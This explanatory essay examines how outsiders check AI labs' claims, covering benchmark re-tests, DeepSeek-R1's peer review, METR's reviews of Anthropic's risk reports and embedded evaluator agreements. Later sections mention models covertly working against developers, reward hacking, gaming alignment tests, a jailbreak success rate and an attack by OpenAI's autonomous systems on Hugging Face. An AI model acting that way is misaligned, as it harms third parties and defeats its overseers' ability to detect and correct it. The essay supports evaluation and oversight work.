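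Scores can vary for many reasons, so a disagreement between testers doesn't mean that either was dishonest. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of those gaps may be due to chance.

### Scores that outsiders confirmed

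The best evidence that labs usually report accurate scores is a comparison by Epoch AI. Epoch took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA-Diamond score with the score from its own test.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
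| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |

The table omits the eighth developer, Mistral, because it had published no score and Epoch AI used a third party's instead. For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error. A result beyond about 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant, and the largest was 1.0, for Maverick. Six of the seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI did, and across all seven the developers' scores were an average of 1.1 points higher. Chance could easily produce this pattern, but so could a slight tendency to settle doubtful choices in ways that raise the score.

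Maverick's GPQA score in the table held up even though Meta's leaderboard entry for the same family of models had misled people, so a company can be accurate about one number and misleading about another. GPQA-Diamond is also easy to re-test because it has fixed questions with four possible answers each. It leaves much less room for choices about tools and budgets than a test where the model has to write software or attack a network.

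### DeepSeek's choice of tests

A lab can report every score correctly and still make its model look better by choosing favorable tests. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as leading American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

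CAISI combined its results with a method borrowed from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converted each model's ability to a score on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four.

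V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA questions, scoring 90% to Opus 4.6's 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Contamination of the public questions would produce this pattern. Alternatively, DeepSeek might have chosen tests that suited its model, or V4 might be weaker at long programming tasks. CAISI's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

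CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have selected them to fit those results. But it is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. Its favorable findings about Chinese models offer some reassurance. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. This broadly supported Z.ai's claim to have the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests.

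### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. AISI's results supported Anthropic's claim. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that the model could attack a well-defended company.

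In June, Epoch AI combined the available cybersecurity scores into one index. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Some of the sceptics had been looking at results for an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5. The index isn't fully independent, because several of its scores come from the labs' own documents.

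Anthropic was right about exploitation, but its claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 large organisations using Mythos Preview, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and an older model with the same funding might have found many of the same ones, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked networking software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

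### Astra's launch-day scores

The most striking result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. Forlini reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, independently got the same result when it gave the model a particularly powerful set of tools. With the test's standard tools, Astra scored 63%. That was still far better than any other publicly available model, but much of the 99.9% score depended on the more powerful tools.

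Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. These percentages match a test of 41 problems, the number Epoch AI keeps private in that set, so Fable's initial drop was a difference of four problems, from 36 correct to 32.

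OpenAI said that scores normally vary by a few points and that it wanted the numbers to reflect the models people could use. Not every change favoured Astra, since two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test. A brief note beside each changed score would have prevented most of the suspicion.

Labs, like academic researchers, often copy rivals' scores instead of measuring them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took at least some comparison scores from other reports, while only eight reran the competing models under a single set-up. Eight included any third-party test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that independent checks arrive weeks to months after release, when most people have already formed a view of the model.

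### Proofs, enzymes and unreleased models

Some claims need no re-test. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

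Both results come with machine-checked proofs. In a language such as Lean, which OpenAI used for the main Poincaré result, the author writes every definition and step of the argument as code. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A reader has to run the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem, which is far less work than following the whole proof. The outcome doesn't depend on OpenAI's reputation, prompts or computing resources.

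The proof verifies the theorem but not the account of how OpenAI found it. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Settling the dispute would require evidence from private conversations and company records.

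On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a post that month that this proof also has a version a computer can check. Readers can accept either theorem without deciding who deserves credit.

Mathematicians can check the Poincaré result without access to the model that produced it, but the proof doesn't show how often that model fails on problems of similar difficulty. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could produce the same proof as one that succeeds every time.

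Anthropic's main biological discovery of 2026 is much harder to verify. In September the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Other researchers can look for the same sequences and compare them with known enzymes, but they would have to produce the enzymes and test them in a laboratory to find out what the system does. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

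This finding also led to a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. A successful laboratory experiment would show what the enzymes do, but not how much of the discovery was Claude's.

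Claims about the abilities of unreleased models are even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI changed one of GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity scores from 5.5% to 11.5% and later explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, so no customer could have reproduced it. Outsiders can test an entirely internal model only if the company agrees.

### Which claims get a second test

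Disputed claims give a distorted picture of labs' accuracy because suspicious results attract more scrutiny. Martínez looked into GPT-4's bar exam result partly because it was 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5's, while the gain on the LSAT was 40. LMArena re-tested Maverick after users complained.

Re-tests can overstate how often labs inflate scores when outsiders choose the scores that look odd. Suppose, hypothetically, that labs publish 1,000 scores and seriously inflate 50 of them. Outsiders re-test half of the inflated scores but only 2% of the 950 sound ones, which makes 25 re-tests of inflated scores and 19 of sound ones. More than half of the re-tests would find a serious problem, although only 5% of the published scores were inflated.

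Re-tests can also make labs look more reliable than they are, because outsiders mostly re-run public benchmarks on released models, which is easy to do, rather than the unpublished biological tests behind a lab's safety case. Reproducing a lab's GPQA-Diamond scores gives only slight support to its claim that a model falls below a biological danger threshold, since the lab has much more freedom to choose the test, the pass mark and the interpretation when it assesses biological risk.

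Epoch AI's GPQA comparison and CAISI's pre-selected tests are more informative than a collection of famous disputes, because neither group chose its cases based on how doubtful the lab's numbers looked. An evaluator could go further by drawing claims at random from recent system cards, including safety claims, and asking the labs for what it needs to test them. It would also need to report any refusals, since the claims a lab won't let anyone test may be less reliable than the rest.

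## What outside reviewers found, and on what terms they work

Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, but judging a lab's reasoning about risk usually requires the lab's cooperation. Labs have sought outside judgement in two main ways. DeepSeek submitted a paper about its model R1 to a journal, while Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators they chose see private evidence.

### DeepSeek-R1 at *Nature*

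DeepSeek posted its report on R1 in January 2025 and submitted a version to *Nature* the next month. Eight referees reviewed it. The journal accepted the paper in July and published it on 17 September, with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's replies. *Nature* believed that R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review.

The paper's main claim was that a model can learn to reason by trial and error, without human-written solutions to imitate. DeepSeek gave an early version, R1-Zero, problems with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer i received a reward rᵢ. The training method then compared that reward with those of the other answers in the group:

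Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

The referees asked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. DeepSeek said it had removed any text that shared a run of ten words or word-pieces with a test question or solution, which eliminated about six million documents in mathematics alone. It conceded that this filter would miss paraphrased questions, so older benchmarks might still be contaminated. It also added results on tests released after the model.

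Referees also objected that the manuscript had little on safety, and DeepSeek added a section comparing R1 with rival models. It toned down language that made the model sound human and gave more detail about the training data. The published version put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. One of the main results in the preprint was that training raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%, but in *Nature* the final score was 77.9%.

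OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not done so deliberately, but that its underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s reporters that he could not be completely sure of the denial but found it plausible, because other groups had since got good results with similar methods and no OpenAI data. The referees could make DeepSeek answer in public but could not inspect its training records.

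In an editorial published with the paper, *Bring us your LLMs*, *Nature* invited other companies to submit their models for peer review. It argued that outside referees stop developers from choosing only the benchmarks on which their models do well, and that companies can go through review without giving away their secrets. The R1 paper supports the first point fairly well but is weaker evidence for the second, because DeepSeek had already released the model's weights and had less to hide than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Even so, DeepSeek published only samples of its training data.

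Acceptance by *Nature* did not settle whether reinforcement learning "incentivizes reasoning", as the title of DeepSeek's paper puts it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained this way beat the base models they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Training seemed to make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, without extending the range of problems they could solve. The experiments mostly used smaller models than R1, so the finding may not apply to R1. NeurIPS accepted this paper a few days after *Nature* published DeepSeek's, and later named it a runner-up for best paper, so two sets of referees approved papers whose conclusions are in tension.

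In the new safety section of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two weeks after the paper appeared, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The two comparisons used different versions of R1 and different rival models, so they do not contradict each other, and CAISI has a national interest in the result. But a reader of the *Nature* paper alone would probably have underestimated how easily people could misuse the model.

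Peer review improved the R1 paper considerably. It could hardly have affected the model's release, since people had downloaded R1 millions of times before the reviewed version came out.

### METR's review of a risk report

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed documents that did not go through a journal. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report which argued, among other things, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model able to replace human researchers could speed up the development of more powerful AI, or of weapons, so much that no one could respond in time. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined only that argument.

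Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

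The lowest answer a participant could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result in support of very low risk, although a 30% chance of crossing a danger threshold is not low. Surveying more people would not have fixed this, because they would all have been estimating the same probability. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

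At first, 11 of the 16 chose the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged the other five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that staff may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation, and that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

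One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

The wording of the survey may also have influenced people's answers. Its title included ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed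 them down by 19%.

METR raised two objections that would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every dangerous field, including biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Second, it treated full automation as the danger point, but progress could become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction while models ran all the experiments and wrote all the code.

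METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Because METR had its own evidence, its agreement adds more support than a second reader's approval of the same survey would have. METR also distinguished between whether the conclusion was true and whether the report argued for it adequately, which referees are supposed to do but which hardly any lab report has had anyone do in public.

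The review took about seven weeks. Anthropic shared private material on 6 March, and METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the final text on 27 April. That was faster than *Nature*'s review of R1 but too slow to inform anyone about the newest model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April. Neither the risk report nor the review covered that model.

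METR delivered two versions of its review. The first assessed the report as it stood, and the second assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the tools. METR advises people to read the first. Journal readers normally see only the corrected paper, so METR's readers learned more about what had gone wrong.

Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review or remove sensitive information from it, though METR could say if anything had been removed. Anthropic did neither. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Because Anthropic had a veto, readers still cannot know whether a much harsher review would have been published.

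### The private version of the August report

Anthropic gave METR far more access later in the year. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and looked at internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

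The reviewers also read a private version of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

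The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it presented as a clear negative what Anthropic privately regarded as close. An outsider with only the public document could not have known this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the main conclusion, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

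METR published that review on 5 November alongside its own broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the study, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the main measurement, growth in a combined index of test scores, as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed how unsure it was.

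Readers can do little to check these conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Hardwig's terms, the public still has to rely on someone else, but now relies on METR, which saw the evidence, instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

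Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If a document explains how a lab doubled its rate of progress, rivals may copy the method, which is what many people who worry about the acceleration would least want. The secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, so safety and commercial motives are as hard to separate here as in the GPT-4 report.

### What companies do with the findings

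Researchers normally have to answer a referee's objections before their paper can appear, but nothing forces a lab to answer an outside evaluator. Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to find out how often labs do, in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

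Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these as unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the labs' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). It found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

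The 86% can include warnings that companies acted on, so it is not the share they ignored. To count as responding, a company had to publicly describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. A lab that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Labs may have good reason to keep quiet about a fix, because describing it can help attackers get around it. They may also have withdrawn the model, disputed the finding or already been working on the problem.

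The study therefore establishes a lower limit. Companies acted publicly, specifically and with attribution on 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, but the share on which they did something useful could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%. A study with access to the labs' internal records could narrow that range. The lack of a visible response is a problem in itself for the public, because outsiders can't tell whether a danger has been fixed or neglected. Casper has long argued for stronger disclosure rules, and counting only attributed responses suits that argument, but the paper states its definition openly.

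METR's reviews of Anthropic show that evaluators can get a direct response when the lab has agreed to the process. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in at least two places. Simula's researchers had no such agreement when they criticised Anthropic's June system card, and Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went first, comparing the arrangement to the supervisors some governments place inside banks. Sam Altman followed on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's promise came after details emerged of an attack by its autonomous systems on Hugging Face.

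Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff received employee-like access. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held in the spring, though it can still require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

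"Narrow" is hard to reconcile with the assessment METR published three weeks later, from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. But most of the work for that assessment was done before the announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, so the next METR report will be a better test of whether "narrow" is accurate.

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a different subject. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It plans to assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during use inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards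 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, compared with the three days Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has also provisionally agreed to test the monitoring systems. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can set its own priorities within that run (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

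The terms on which outside reviewers work matter as much as the access they get. The table compares METR's arrangement with Anthropic to the two OpenAI arrangements that the evaluators have described most fully.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | Covert subversion by models, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI's alignment tests |
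| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the lab can keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

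The last row has no real equivalent in a system card. If a lab leaves something out of its own document, readers usually do not learn that anything is missing. An evaluator that can report a refusal gives readers a reason to adjust their beliefs, even if it cannot say what the lab withheld. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is probably the most important restriction in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will have access to at least one such model. Labs keep some of their strongest models internal, so the public won't see results for the systems outsiders know least about. A complete, unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access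 or redactions to that committee.

An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can reasonably want to prevent one person's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But if an employee reveals something damaging that no document records, the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report only that the company had declined to confirm a statement.

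Unlike ordinary critics, who can publish at once, outside evaluators may also be asked to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. OpenAI's November agreements let it ask for delays. Security researchers similarly wait before publishing software flaws, which works well as long as the delay has a limit.

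### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the labs. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

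Accenture has a different arrangement, in which Anthropic pays the consulting firm to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

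An evaluator funded by donations has less reason to please the lab, but few donors could match $1 billion. If evaluation grows to the size the labs now describe, most of the people doing it may work for firms the labs pay, as the auditors hired under the White House Accord presumably will.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the hardest of OpenAI's four to call an outside reviewer. It will publish some results, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests some independence.

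### The case against the arrangements

Several AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

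OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Her description of the access may be accurate, but it doesn't address the complaint about Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible evaluators do useful work, but still concluded that the company had not kept the promise.

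Other critics think that even full access would not be enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to stand aside.

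The point about authority seems right, since a bank cannot ask its government supervisor to leave, while Anthropic could end METR's access. The comparison with accountants is also fair, but METR's published work is evidence that friendship has not made it useless. METR told readers that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in its own survey, that the survey could not support the conclusion, and that a key public sentence was less informative than it should have been. However, METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. That could be because the risk was low, and METR's independence will be easier to judge once it has had to tell a lab that the risk is high.

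Another essay, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, comes from inside the campaign group ControlAI. It denies that evaluators are independent and argues that they shift the burden of proof away from the companies, because evaluators have to demonstrate danger when labs should have to demonstrate safety. The burden-of-proof criticism fits some evaluations well, particularly a few days of testing before a launch, after which evaluators' silence can look like approval, but it fits METR's review of the February report poorly, because METR asked whether Anthropic had proved its case and found that it had not.

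In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet. She points out that an auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted method of checking it, and the study of whether AI systems might escape human control has few of either. A lab can report good scores on tests of a model's alignment, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. She would rather the evidence were public, so that many researchers could argue about it and settle on standards. This is a strong argument against redaction. An accountant can sign off confidential accounts because the profession has agreed how to read them, but two competent evaluators could look at the same secret evidence about an AI model and disagree, and the public would hear only from the one the lab had let in.

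More than 100 experts signed an open letter on outside evaluation in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out what Apollo thought embedded evaluation needed, seven weeks before its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. It also proposed that labs state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or refute, and its four claims about OpenAI's models follow that plan.

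Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It argues that evaluators who see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions can narrow the gap between what a company and the public know. The 1.97 episode supports this, as it came to light only because an evaluator had read both versions of the report.

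### Evaluators compared with referees

Outside evaluators do some of what referees do and much that referees cannot, but they hold a weaker position in relation to the author.

| | R1 at *Nature* | METR's spring review | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | The journal's editors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The lab, which may also approve individual staff |
| What the reviewers could see | The manuscript, extra material from DeepSeek and the public model | The risk report and selected private evidence | Some internal models and records, and in some cases staff |
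| Who could block the author's document | *Nature*, for the journal version | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside the lab |
| Who could block or limit the review | *Nature* | Anthropic, by veto or redaction | The lab, by redaction and in some cases delay |

A journal can reject a paper on its reviewers' advice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report in the spring, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review. Anthropic has since given up that power over METR, but neither its arrangement nor OpenAI's gives evaluators any power over the lab's own report. An evaluator who finds the lab's argument inadequate can say so, but the lab can still release the model without changing the argument.

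Outside evaluators have much better access than journal referees. *Nature*'s referees had to accept DeepSeek's account of where its training data came from, while METR has read internal documents at Anthropic, interviewed staff and compared a private report with the public one. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee sometimes noticed a serious flaw that the other had missed in the same paper. An evaluator with several weeks, a technical staff and the raw evidence may catch problems that no such committee could see.

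Journals also keep most of their criticism private. When *Nature* rejects a paper, readers normally never learn what the referees thought, and the authors can submit it elsewhere. METR published its objections under its own name, to a report that was already out. Being named makes METR accountable for its judgement, but METR also needs the goodwill of the company it criticises for its next assessment, whereas a journal referee is usually anonymous and loses nothing by recommending rejection.

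Labs could reduce the pressure on evaluators without disclosing anything more. If a government or an industry fund paid the evaluators and assigned them to labs, an evaluator could publish a harsh review without risking its income or its next assignment. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, but it hasn't offered to let anyone else choose its evaluators.
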